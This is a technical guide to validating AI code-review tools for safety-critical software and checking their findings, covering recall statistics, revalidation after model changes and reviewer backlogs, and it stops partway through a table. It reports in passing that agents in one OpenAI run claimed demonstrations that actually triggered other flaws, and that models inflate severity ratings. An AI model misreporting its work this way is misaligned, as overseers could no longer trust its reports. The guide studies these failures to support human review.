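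| Open a problem report | **Proposed:** automatic, marked "suspected"; the tool's explanation, the code location and the tool version | **Proposed:** as for high | **Proposed:** one engineer confirms the finding first; a short reason |
| Change the code | **Required:** approval and verification under change control; in aviation, someone other than the programmer checks the code against its low-level requirements. **Proposed:** the same independence in other sectors; a test that fails before the change and passes after it | **Required:** approval and verification under change control. **Proposed:** a second engineer reads the change; a test as for high | **Required:** approval and verification under change control. **Proposed:** the author may review the change if the existing tests pass |
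| Correct products in the field | **Required:** change control for the new software. **Proposed:** a panel with at least one member from outside the project; the fault reproduced in the shipped version and an updated hazard analysis | **Required:** change control for the new software. **Proposed:** the quality manager and an engineer who did not write the code; the fault reproduced in the shipped version | **Required:** change control for the new software. **Proposed:** the product's manager, usually as part of the next regular release |

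Every entry in the dismissal row is a proposal. Change control starts from a problem report, so it doesn't cover a finding that someone dismisses before opening one. A company can cover these findings by writing its own dismissal rule into the procedure for using the tool. If a finding already has a problem report, the sector's rules for closing the report apply as well.

Automatic reports could also fill the main defect list with hundreds of suspected defects, making confirmed ones hard to find. It is better to keep suspected defects in a separate controlled list and move each one to the main list when an engineer confirms it. The company must still apply its dismissal rule to everything on the separate list.

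Field corrections may also involve legal duties to inform an authority or customers. These duties differ between sectors, and the table doesn't cover them. A company also can't use the table to justify dropping a review that a standard requires.

The company has to decide which column of the table a finding belongs in. This usually depends on the component's integrity level, but a defect in a minor component can sometimes interfere with a critical one. For example, if the log viewer runs on the same processor as the brake controller and can overwrite the controller's memory, a finding about how the viewer writes to memory belongs in the "high" column.

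## Validating the tool and revalidating it after updates

A company needs to know how often its tool is wrong before it can set sensible rules for dismissing findings. It measures this by running the tool on code whose defects it already knows. The result applies only to the model, prompt and settings tested, so the company also has to decide which changes require a new test.

### Writing down the intended use

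Validation starts with a statement of what the tool is for, specific enough that a test could prove it wrong. For an infusion pump's dose controller, the statement might read: "In C files of up to 1,500 lines, the tool reports suspected memory errors and code that departs from its low-level requirements. Engineers review all the code whether or not the tool reports anything."

The statement should also list what the tool doesn't cover, because a tool can skip material without warning. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) ran five AI set-ups on wolfSSL, an encryption library for embedded devices. None could read its hand-written assembly code or one of its header files, so all five missed the four known defects in that code.

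Long files cause a similar problem if the tool cuts off whatever exceeds the model's input limit. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) found that about 49% of vulnerable functions were too long for models limited to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Current models accept far more, but the test should still include the longest files the statement allows.

### Three sources of test defects

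The company's own problem reports are usually the easiest source of defects for testing the tool. Testers restore the code as it was before each fix and check whether the tool reports the defect. These defects are real and come from the kind of code the tool will review. However, somebody has already found all of them, so the set contains too few of the defects that people tend to miss. If the tool also tends to miss those, the test overstates its recall.

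Another risk of using public defects is that the model may have seen both the flawed code and its fix in training. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, split 834 samples of Linux kernel code by date and found no measurable advantage on the older ones. But the best detection score was 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, so there was little performance for memorisation to inflate. *BenchChecker* (2026) found that closed-source models did significantly worse at fixing bugs when the test left out samples they had probably seen. Evertz and colleagues leaked 20% of a test set into a model's fine-tuning data, which raised its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by 0.08 to 0.11.

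It is safer to assume that a tool's results on public defects overstate its performance, because those defects may have been in its training data. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) describes two practical checks. In the first, researchers gave the models only the names of the test cases and asked which were vulnerable. The models were right about half the time, so they had not memorised the answers. The second tested one model on defects that developers had fixed 10 to 12 months after its training ended. A company's private code mostly avoids the problem, provided the supplier doesn't train on what customers send, but the problem still affects the open-source libraries in the company's product.

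**Seeded defects.** Engineers can test the tool on defects they plant themselves, which lets them choose the types and know the exact number, but these may be easier to spot than natural defects. Public collections of artificial defects, such as the Juliet suite, are worse tests. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that they are probably in the training data and contain artefacts that reveal the defect type without any analysis of the code.

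The number of defects in each file also affects the share that the tool finds. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B found 70% of the defects in C files that contained one, but only 15% in files that contained nine. For a larger model, the share fell from 91% to 39%. A tester who plants nine defects in one file to save time will therefore underestimate how well the tool does on ordinary code, so it is better to plant one defect per copy of a file.

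Testers can also run the tool on an old version of the product and check whether it finds the defects that people have found in that version since. Wu and colleagues did this with wolfSSL, where the notes for the next three releases named 68 vulnerabilities. The researchers located 64 of them in the old code, and the best of the five set-ups found 33 of those.

Defects found later are the fairest of the three sources because nobody chose them with the tool in mind, but they leave out defects that nobody has found yet and those that developers fixed without announcing them. The model's training must have ended before the fixes became public. A sensible test uses defects found later for the main recall figure and seeded defects for dangerous types that rarely appear in the records. The two results should be reported separately.

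### Deciding what counts as a hit

If a tool flags enough places in the code, some will be near real defects by chance. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026) measured this effect on Autoware, an open-source driving system. The researchers identified 46 weak locations by searching 7,561 later code changes for fixes, and counted a finding within ten lines of a weak location as a hit. With a plain prompt, the model Codestral 22B reached 70% recall. When the researchers moved its findings to random lines in the functions it had flagged, recall was still 33%. An engineer should therefore read each hit to confirm that it describes the defect.

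Findings about requirements are even harder to score automatically. Di Miscio and Saracino compare their tool's output with a "golden data set" and warn that traditional text measures incorrectly score distinctions that matter for safety. "The valve shall open" and "the valve shall not open" differ by one word, so a measure that counts shared words rates them as nearly identical.

The test also needs code without the defects, since a tool that flags every function has perfect recall. Zibaeirad and Vieira paired each flawed sample with its fixed version and scored each model on the share of flawed code it flagged minus the share of fixed code it cleared. Scores ranged from −85.5 percentage points, for a model that passed almost everything, to +94.8, for one that flagged almost everything.

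Some of the clean code should look suspicious. *RealVuln* (2026) includes 120 such traps. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that appears to send a query to a database but only prints it. Claude models reported a database vulnerability there in all 25 runs.

A filter that removes false alarms needs to be tested for whether it also discards real defects. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) discusses a filter that discarded 37 of 43 false warnings from real projects. The sample contained no real defects, so the test could not show whether the filter would discard those too.

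Testers shouldn't count a finding as false just because it matches no known defect. In another of Snyk's test projects, all 25 runs reported a vulnerability that Snyk's own analyser had missed and that the researchers consider probably real. To estimate precision, engineers have to check at least a random sample of the unmatched findings. AI can help when there are many to check. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), researchers had OpenAI's Codex judge 6,442 reports, then checked 621 by hand and found that 94% of those labels were accurate.

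### How many test defects are enough

Suppose the tool finds all *n* defects in the test. If its true miss rate is *p* and the defects are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 defects without a miss, the miss rate could still be about 10%. A company that wants to claim a miss rate under 1% needs about 300 test defects, and more if the tool misses any:

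| Misses in the test | Defects needed to claim under 10% | Under 5% | Under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Most tools miss far more than this, so a company will usually need an interval around the measured recall. If the tool finds a share *r* of *n* defects, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

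An AI system built by the security firm Forescout rediscovered 33 of 82 known vulnerabilities in network software for devices, according to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026). That is a recall of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 51%.

Very small tests can be misleading. Wu and colleagues first tested Anthropic's open-source tool on only nine wolfSSL defects, and it found none of them. That result is compatible with a recall of up to 28%, and on the larger set the tool found 15 of 64 defects, or 23%. Repeating a test doesn't add defects to it, so five runs on 64 defects still cover only 64.

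The company should also calculate recall for each type of defect. Forescout's system did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic and worse on faults in logic or design. Suppose a tool finds 60% of memory errors and 20% of logic faults. Its recall is 52% on a test set of 80% memory errors and 20% logic faults, but 32% on a product whose defects are 30% memory errors and 70% logic faults. Splitting the test set by defect type makes each estimate less certain. If the tool finds 8 of 20 timing faults, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 22% to 61%.

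### Results on safety-critical code and documents

No published result comes close to showing that a tool misses almost nothing. On wolfSSL, the five set-ups found between 5% and 52% of the 64 vulnerabilities, and all five missed 21 of them. One of the 21 was the reuse of a number that the encryption requires to be different each time. This fault is visible only across a series of messages, whereas the best-performing system looks for dangerous operations at single places in the code.

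Haque and colleagues tested two models on Autoware, running them on their own computer and prompting each in four ways. Recall ranged from 22% to 76%. Three of four conventional analysers found none of the 46 locations and the fourth found one, even though the researchers had written driving-software rules for two of the analysers. Precision was between 12% and 19%, but these figures are lower bounds because every unconfirmed finding counted as false. The researchers tried to confirm 187 findings by running the code, but 173 of the test programs failed to compile.

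*CyberLLM* (2026) reports a test on nine modules of automotive code in C, C++ and Rust with 47 labelled vulnerabilities. The tool found 55% of them, and about 70% after the developers added a second pass. The precision figure is based on only two clean files, so it is a poor guide to how many false alarms an engineer would face.

*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a flight-control experiment on nine small Lockheed Martin systems of 41 to 251 lines each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each written requirement into a check, and a conventional program then tried to prove that the code passed it. The accuracy was 46.5%, similar to that of NASA's existing tools, but with fewer false alarms. Before the experiment, the researchers had established that the code met 12 requirements and violated 17, but they could not settle another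 29, so a complete answer key may not exist even for programs this small.

The evidence on safety documents is thinner. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review assurance cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) from the healthcare, automotive and computing fields. They rated the models' comments for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and found that some were generic or invented. These ratings don't measure how many flaws in the arguments the models missed.

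Newer models will probably do better on all of these tests. Even so, the variation in results between set-ups on the same code is a good reason for a company to measure its own tool rather than rely on a published figure.

### Why runs differ and what combining them does

An LLM writes its output one token at a time, picking each partly at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, the parallel calculations on a graphics processor can change the result, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) explains. Some models, including GPT-5, don't let users set the temperature.

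Wu and colleagues ran the same tool ten times on Pillow, an image-processing library, and gave the model the same 8,115 suspicious places each time. The runs produced similar numbers of findings, between 125 and 147, but often flagged different places. Of the 243 places flagged across the ten runs, only 56 were flagged in every run.

Two tools with the same average recall can benefit differently from repeated runs. A tool that finds the same 40% of defects every time still finds 40% after three runs, whereas one with an independent 40% chance of finding each defect in each run finds 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, on average. The results for Pillow were a mixture of the two. Other people later disclosed 21 vulnerabilities in the version tested. A typical run reported one of them, and the ten runs together reported four. More runs could have found at most five, because earlier stages of the tool had not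 passed the other 16 to the model.

Combining different models can help too. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), 24 set-ups, run twice each, found 265 confirmed security flaws in total, and the best set-up found 160 of them. Paina and colleagues saw much less benefit from switching models, but that was after nine runs of the first model.

Pooling findings from several runs also accumulates false alarms. Tal and colleagues compared Claude's findings with those of Snyk's conventional analyser over five runs. About 85% of the findings that matched the analyser's appeared in every run, compared with 14% of the others. Some of the others were real, but many were false alarms, and each new run added more.

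A hypothetical tool tested on 50 known defects illustrates the effect. The tool finds 30 of them in every run, has a 30% chance of finding each of another 10, and never finds the last 10. Each run also produces the same 10 false alarms and 20 new ones.

| Rule | Real defects found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 33 | 30 | 66% | 52% |
| Three runs, keep everything | 37 | 70 | 73% | 34% |
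| Three runs, keep what appears at least twice | 32 | 10 | 64% | 76% |

For highly critical code, the company should keep every finding and have engineers check the recurring ones first. Discarding the rest would save a lot of work, but it would dismiss those findings automatically. The company should validate whichever rule it chooses along with the tool.

### Setting acceptance limits

The company should set its limits before it sees the results, and apply them to the lower end of the interval. If the limit for recall is 50%, a tool that finds 33 of 64 defects fails, because its interval starts at 40%. It would have to find at least 40 to pass.

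The minimum acceptable recall depends on how people will use the tool. If engineers review all the code anyway, low recall has little effect on safety, and the main question is whether the extra defects it finds are worth the time spent on false alarms. If the tool will replace a review, it should at least match the reviewers' recall on the same test.

Each dangerous type of defect needs its own limit. If a tool passes for memory errors but fails for timing faults, the company can still use it after removing timing faults from the statement of intended use. The people who write the prompts should tune them on a separate set of defects and not see the acceptance set, because a prompt tuned to the acceptance set will do better on those defects than on any others.

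### Recording the configuration and watching the tool in use

Evertz and colleagues point out that one model name can refer to several versions. They showed that precision and recall can change significantly with the version and with quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They recommend recording the exact snapshot, for example by its version identifier or the date of access. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) adds that suppliers can change the default temperature, so a company should set it explicitly where the model allows it.

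The record should cover the prompts, the program that selects files, the reference documents and rules the tool consults, any filter applied afterwards, the number of runs, and how the company combines their results. Each finding needs a link to this record.

FDA expects software in a quality system to remain in a "validated state" throughout its life, and mentions continuous performance monitoring as one way to support this. Whenever testing, a customer or a manual review reveals a defect, someone should check whether the tool had reported it. Over time, these checks give an estimate of the tool's recall on the company's own product, and the company can add every defect the tool missed to the next test set.

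The second is a short, regular check with defects that the tool found in every validation run. If there are 20 of them and the tool has a 2% chance of missing each one, three or more misses would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of checks, so that many misses would probably mean that something has changed. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but Wu and colleagues found that the model's verdicts on places it examined together tended to change together. The 20 defects should therefore go to the model in separate requests.

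### Which changes call for a new test

A newer model can find more defects overall but miss more of the ones that matter most. Tal and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort and Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. The newer set-up had slightly higher recall (71% against 68%), but precision fell from 92% to 70%. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run malicious code, recall fell from 100% to 70%. These figures measure agreement with Snyk's own analyser, which was the reference, but a company would want to know about a drop like this before upgrading.

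Prompts and reference material can matter as much as the model. When Haque and colleagues added a list of weaknesses in driving software to the prompt, recall rose from 22% to 43% for one model and from 70% to 76% for the other. When they also added descriptions of past vulnerabilities, which the tool looked up for each function, recall fell to 33% and 65%. Each figure comes from a single run, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

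A company can save work by keeping a regression set, a smaller fixed collection of defects and clean code that it reruns after minor changes. ISO 13485 doesn't list which changes need which test, so the following division is a proposal:

| Change | Test before further use |
|---|---|
| New model, model version or quantization | Full validation |
| Unannounced change by the supplier | Full validation |
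| New programming language, type of product or reliance on the tool | Full validation for the new use |
| New wording of the prompt, or new sampling settings | Regression set |
| New instructions about what to look for | Regression set, and full validation for the affected types of defect |
| New reference documents or detection rules | Regression set, and new tests for the defects they concern |
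| New layout of the reports | Check that every finding still reaches the reviewers |

If a regression result falls outside the range that the old version produced over several runs, the company should go on to full validation.

An unannounced change to the tool is the hardest to manage because the company may not know when it happened. The company should treat the tool as unvalidated since the last regular check it passed. Findings that engineers have confirmed since then remain valid, but the company should review any decision that relied on the tool reporting no defects.

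A company that uses a hosted model should ask for a fixed snapshot and put the supplier's answers to these questions in the contract:

- How long will the snapshot remain available, and how much notice will the supplier give before withdrawing it?
- Can the hardware, quantization, hidden instructions or safety filters change while the version name stays the same?
- Does every response include the exact version that produced it?
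- When did the model's training data end, and will the supplier train on the company's code or test set?

Some device makers may also have to notify FDA of a software change. For devices with premarket approval, the strictest route to the US market, the agency recommends a 30-day notice if a change to production or quality system software could foreseeably compromise safety. Other changes may go in the annual report. This guidance concerns manufacturing changes, so it may not apply to a tool that engineers use only in design.

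### When a new version disagrees with earlier decisions

Two versions will disagree about individual findings even if they are equally good. On Pillow, one run of the small model gpt-5-mini covered 79% of the findings from another run of the same model, and 78% of those from the larger GPT-5.5. The company should run the old version several times before retiring it, because otherwise it can't tell whether a missing finding is due to the upgrade or to ordinary variation between runs.

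If the new version of the tool doesn't report a defect that an engineer has confirmed, the problem report stays open. The engineer confirmed the defect from evidence in the code, and that evidence hasn't changed.

If the new version reports a finding that engineers dismissed earlier, someone should compare its explanation with the recorded reason for the dismissal. The dismissal can stand if the test or code it was based on is unchanged and the new explanation adds nothing. If the tool now describes another way for the fault to occur, the finding is open again and the company's usual dismissal rule applies.

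The new version may also report a defect in code where the old one reported nothing. Once an engineer confirms the defect, it counts as a miss for the old version and goes into the test set. If the company shortened a review because the old version reported nothing, it should run the new version on all the code that decision affected, including code in products already in the field, starting with the components whose failure would do the most harm.

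## Checking a finding, from report to decision

A reviewer checking a finding has to establish whether the fault exists, whether it can occur in the product and what harm it could do, and then record a decision that somebody else can check later. The procedure proposed here draws on how several large scanning programmes handled their findings in 2026. Those programmes look for security vulnerabilities, so some of their practices need changing for safety work.

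### Logging the finding and removing duplicates

The reviewer or the tool first logs the finding with the code revision and the tool version, which here means the tool's whole configuration as the company validated it. Without the revision, "line 88" may point to different code a week later. The revision also helps to show which products have the fault. According to Help Net Security, Forescout found 66 new vulnerabilities in network software and reported 54 of them to the developers because it believed these still affected the latest versions. A manufacturer could not ignore the other 12 if products in the field still ran the older code.

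Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a good model for the log entry. For each vulnerability, Anthropic records the exact revision, the location, a description and the steps to reproduce it. It keeps the severity rating from its model Claude separate from the rating by the outside firm that reviewed the finding. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of each entry, so outsiders can check that nobody has altered it. If the tool is an agent that runs its own tests, the log should also include the session. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the login software company kept a record of every step its agents took so that experts could review them later. With such a log, a reviewer can check whether a test the agent mentions ever ran.

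Removing duplicates is the easiest part to automate. Trail of Bits found that even simple AI tools do it well when they compare new reports with open ones by the affected lines of code (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). Some duplicates still get through. In November 2026, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many of its reported findings turned out to duplicate its other findings.

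Merging two different defects is the more dangerous mistake. Suppose one finding is that a brake controller divides by zero when the car is stopped, and another is that it does so when a failed sensor reports zero while the car is moving. Both point to the same line of code, but a fix for the first may not cover the second. The reviewer should link apparent duplicates, keep them all, and recheck each one after the fix.

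### Reading the code before the explanation

The reviewer should next read the code and its requirement, and write down what the code does at the reported location, before opening the tool's explanation. A language model can explain a false alarm as fluently as a real defect, and a reviewer who starts from the explanation tends to check whether it sounds right. The review software can show only the location and type of defect until the reviewer enters a first judgement. If the fault involves several files, the software should show all the locations.

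Then the reviewer opens the explanation and checks each factual claim in it. To verify "No caller checks the speed", for example, the reviewer has to look at every caller.

### Reproducing the fault

The best evidence for a defect in code is a test that fails because of it. The test's expected result must come from the requirement, not from the code.

The test also has to fail for the reported reason. In October 2026, OpenAI ran AI agents on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In an early run the agents claimed 200 successful demonstrations, but human reviewers found that 20 had triggered a different flaw from the one assigned, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). All 20 flaws were real, but the demonstrations were not evidence for the assigned findings. A reviewer can check for this by removing the suspected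 cause in a scratch copy of the code and rerunning the test. If the test still fails, something else is making it fail.

When a test isn't practical, for example because the fault needs a rare combination of hardware states, the reviewer can instead trace a path from an input to the fault. The trace gives the values and conditions at every step, in enough detail for a colleague to follow it without help.

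For a defect in requirements, the equivalent is a concrete scenario. For the two conflicting torque requirements in the earlier example, the reviewer writes out what each one specifies for the moment 50 milliseconds after a fault, which shows that no software can satisfy both.

### Reachability and hazard

A fault is reachable if the product, as the company builds and configures it, can execute the faulty code under the conditions that trigger it. The reviewer checks the build options, the enabled features, the callers and the range of possible inputs. These checks can take as much work as finding the fault. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) describes an automated system at the security company Palo Alto Networks that identified 4,141 cases in which an application could reach a flaw in a package it used. The system demonstrated the flaw from inside the application in 2,776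 of those cases, about two-thirds.

Safety reviewers need stronger evidence than security reviewers before they dismiss a defect as unreachable. Security teams often set a flaw aside because no attacker could supply the value that triggers it, but a broken sensor might supply it. Code may also be reachable even if nobody has seen it run, since a protective function may run only once in the life of a machine. If a real fault is in a feature that the product disables, the reviewer should confirm the fault and record it as dormant, because the next variant may enable the feature.

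The reviewer then links the fault to an entry in the hazard analysis. That entry determines how strict the rules are for dismissing the fault. If no entry fits, a safety engineer should decide whether the fault is harmless or the analysis is incomplete.

The tool's own severity rating is unreliable. According to Trail of Bits, models rate everything as critical unless given explicit guidance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that people, mostly from outside firms, assessed 1,752 findings that a Claude model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real but only 1,094 to be high or critical. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compares the ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. These models overrated security flaws,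 but a tool that hasn't been given the hazard analysis could just as easily underrate a fault in a brake controller.

### What is enough to confirm or dismiss

A reviewer can confirm a defect with one failing test. Dismissing a finding takes more than a passing test, because the reviewer has to show that the fault can't occur under any condition the product may encounter.

| Disposition | Enough | Not enough |
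|---|---|---|
| Confirm | A test that fails for the reported reason; a complete traced path; for requirements, a scenario in which they conflict or leave a gap | The tool's confidence rating; agreement between several models; a crash with another cause |
| Dismiss | A check elsewhere in the code that blocks the fault in every case; a proof whose assumptions hold in the product; a requirement that calls for the reported behaviour, if that behaviour is safe | A passing test; a failed attempt to reproduce the fault; years without complaints; a second model's disagreement |
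| Defer | A list of the missing evidence, a named person to get it and a date | "Low priority" |

A company can accept weaker evidence for dismissing a finding in software such as a log viewer, where a wrong dismissal would do little harm. A dismissal that relies on a check elsewhere in the code should cite it, so that the finding comes up again if someone removes that check.

### When nobody can reproduce the fault

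Reviewers often can't reproduce a reported fault, especially in embedded software. Finite State (2026), a product security company, reported on its AI-driven analysis of firmware in routers, industrial controllers and car control units. After initial triage, 802 potential vulnerabilities of one kind remained, and the researchers could demonstrate 68 of them. Some of the other 734 may still be real, since the company says that emulated environments and hardware without established testing tools were among the obstacles to demonstrating them.

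How much a failed attempt counts depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose, as in the earlier brake controller example, that 30% of findings are real and a reviewer should dismiss one only if the chance that it is real is below about 2%. If an attempt would reproduce 80% of real faults, the chance that the finding is real after one failure is:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 7.9%

That is low enough to dismiss a finding in the log viewer, where the threshold was 20%, but not in the brake controller. A second failed attempt of the same quality would lower it to 1.7% if the two attempts are independent. Running the same simulation again adds almost no evidence, because whatever hid the fault the first time will probably hide it again. The second attempt should differ, for instance by using real hardware or by feeding the suspect value directly into the function.

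If the finding still can't be settled, the reviewer should defer it. Until someone settles it, the company should treat the fault as real when it decides whether a release is safe. Adding a protective check may take less work than investigating further, but the check is a code change and goes through change control like any other.

### The record

A completed record for an invented finding in a brake controller might look like this:

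| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding and tool | F-0212; tool configuration 14, run 3 |
| Code | Revision 8c41e, wheel speed module, line 88 |
| Related findings | F-0198: same line, different cause |
| First judgement, before the explanation | A failed sensor can report zero; no check found in the two callers |
| Reproduction | Test T-771 fails; it passes when a scratch copy checks for zero |
| Reachability | All variants with hill-hold, if one sensor fails while the car is moving |
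| Hazard | H-07, loss of brake pressure control, ASIL D |
| Severity | Tool: medium. Reviewer: high |
| Disposition | Confirmed; problem report PR-1630 |
| Signature | Name, date, 40 minutes spent |

The reviewer signs for the evidence as well as the verdict. If the rules require a second reviewer, that person should make a separate record before seeing the first reviewer's. The time spent is worth recording because the company needs it to work out how many findings its reviewers can handle.

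### Forescout's 312 candidates

Forescout researchers studied ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device communicate over a network, which manufacturers use in industrial equipment and medical devices. According to Help Net Security, code scanners first applied 32 rules the researchers had drawn from earlier investigations. AI agents then checked whether the suspect code was reachable, and finally the system tried to run the software and trigger each fault. Researchers could step in and guide the work.

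| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Initial findings | 362 |
| After removing duplicates | 312 |
| Confirmed | 99 |
| Automated analysis | about 10 hours |
| Validation | about 80 hours |

Validation therefore took about 15 minutes per candidate and 48 minutes per confirmed vulnerability. About 32% of the candidates were confirmed. Tencent's developers spent a similar time per candidate with a conventional analyser. Infosecurity Magazine describes the 80 hours as manual work. At an assumed 100 dollars an hour, those hours would cost 8,000 dollars, compared with 1,200 to 2,300 dollars for the AI models.

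A manufacturer should plan for more than 15 minutes per candidate, because Forescout's researchers had years of experience with this kind of software, had already studied seven of the ten stacks, and didn't have to link each fault to a hazard analysis. If the software were highly critical and a second engineer had to check each of the 213 unconfirmed candidates before it could be dismissed, that check alone would add about 55 hours.

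Neither outlet reports how many of those 213 the team disproved and how many it failed to reproduce. For a safety record, this difference matters more than the total. None of the 80 hours went to the 49 known vulnerabilities the system had missed.

### How the large programmes check their findings

In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, a finding reaches a maintainer only after Trail of Bits engineers have checked it. They reproduce the evidence, compare the finding with the project's own documentation, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes this review as essential because the models still produce many false alarms. In one of the programme's pipelines, AI judges first reject suspected false alarms and duplicates, so engineers don't see every finding the models produce. By early November the programme had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases,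 according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. Neither company says how many findings the engineers rejected, so the share that passed their review is unknown.

Anthropic publishes the fullest figures, which cover its scanning of open-source software. Its dashboard for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026) lists 37,966 candidate defects. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for it. That leaves about 28,400 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed and no maintainer had received.

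The 94.2% doesn't carry over to the unreviewed findings, because the programme puts the most severe findings first, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. The figure also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Garrity doubts the rate, partly because Anthropic's public ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones at the time of that analysis. But Anthropic also withdraws entries to reissue them with edited details, so withdrawals don't measure false alarms. Garrity's other example is more worrying. Of five findings reported to cURL, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. A safety engineer would count the ordinary bug as a real defect too, but that still makes only two out of five.

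OpenAI relied more on automation in its run on the Linux kernel. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 validated vulnerabilities of one type, from 2,308 candidates. People could not sort that many by hand, so agents tried to trigger each one and succeeded with 1,724 (75%). According to Help Net Security, security researchers then reviewed each demonstration, patch and severity rating before anything went to the kernel's maintainers.

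Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, went furthest, designing its system, NOVA, to need no person until the final review. NOVA replays each candidate in a clean environment, and "gatekeeper" agents decide whether to publish it, archive it or send the project back for another round. The 14,090 findings are those that passed. Zou doesn't report how many findings people examined, or how many candidates the gatekeepers archived. As Help Net Security points out, Unit 42 has not named any affected projects, so outsiders can't check the results.

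| Programme | Findings that people examined | Findings that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Forescout's ten network stacks | 312 candidates, with the help of automated tests | 99 (32%) |
| OpenAI and Trail of Bits | Every one before it reached a maintainer; total not published | 2,055 reported; share not published |
| Anthropic's open-source scanning | 6,376 of 37,966 | 6,009 (94%) |
| OpenAI's Linux kernel scan, early run | 200 claimed demonstrations | 180 showed the assigned flaw (90%) |
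| Unit 42's NOVA | Not published | 14,090 passed automated checks |

The percentages don't rank the tools, because Forescout's people started from raw candidates, while OpenAI's started from demonstrations that agents had already judged successful. A company that buys a tool with a "95% confirmation rate" should ask what happened to the findings before anyone calculated the rate.

One company, AISLE, sees little need for the human check. Its AI system found all 12 of the vulnerabilities that the encryption project OpenSSL announced in January 2026. People at AISLE review the fixes and reports for prominent projects, but *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) says this "only rarely changes anything". AISLE is judging its own product and gives no figure for "rarely". The review is also a last look at finished reports, by which point most of the false alarms should already be gone.

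### When findings outrun reviewers

If a tool reports *a* findings a week and the reviewers can check *c* a week, the backlog after *t* weeks is (*a* − *c*) × *t* findings. A new finding that joins the end of the queue then waits (*a* − *c*) × *t* / *c* weeks.

Suppose two engineers each spend 10 hours a week checking findings, and each check takes 15 minutes. Together they check 80 findings a week, but the tool reports 120. After half a year, 1,040 findings are waiting, and a new one waits 13 weeks to be checked. If 30% of findings are real, the queue contains about 312 real defects. If each check takes 25 minutes instead, the engineers check only 48 findings a week, and the wait after half a year is 39 weeks.

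Anthropic has a backlog of this kind and calls human review "the rate limiting step". Even if the outside firms did all their reviews in the seven months after the project's April launch, they averaged about 900 a month. At that pace, the remaining 28,400 candidates would take more than two and a half years to review, not counting new ones.

The obvious remedy is more reviewers. A third engineer in the example would raise capacity to 120 findings a week, which just matches the tool's output and leaves nothing spare for holidays or difficult findings. Where companies can't add reviewers, they have several ways of choosing which findings people read.

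**Ranking by hazard** moves findings from the most dangerous components to the front of the queue. Forescout recommends similarly ranking vulnerabilities by reachability, exploitability and effect on operations. Ranking is the safest of these remedies because it doesn't close any findings. But if the queue never shrinks, the findings at the bottom are in effect dismissed, even though they are still logged as open.

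Sampling, in which people check a random selection of findings, is a good way to estimate how many findings of a certain kind are real, but it doesn't show which of the unchecked ones are real. If all 30 findings in a sample prove false, up to about 10% of the others could still be real. A company that then closes 600 unread findings may be dismissing nearly 60 real defects.

A company can also require the tool to supply a reproducible test before a person looks at the finding. This removes most false alarms, and it works for more than crashes, since 92% of NOVA's findings fell outside the categories that conventional crash-hunting tools handle well. However, faults that depend on timing or hardware are harder to reproduce, and requirements defects may have no test at all. If the company closes every finding that lacks a test, it will dismiss these kinds of defects before anyone reads the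 reports.

The last option is to filter the findings with a second model. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) recommends using a different model from the one that made the finding, and describes validators that try to disprove each finding. No person sees the findings that the filter rejects unless the company arranges for it.

Some invented error rates make the comparison easier. Of the 120 weekly findings, 36 are real. The tool can supply a test for 70% of the real defects and, wrongly, for 5% of the false alarms. The second model rejects 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the real defects.

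| What the team does each week | Findings people read | Real defects among them | Real defects left waiting | Real defects closed unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads in order of arrival | 80 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
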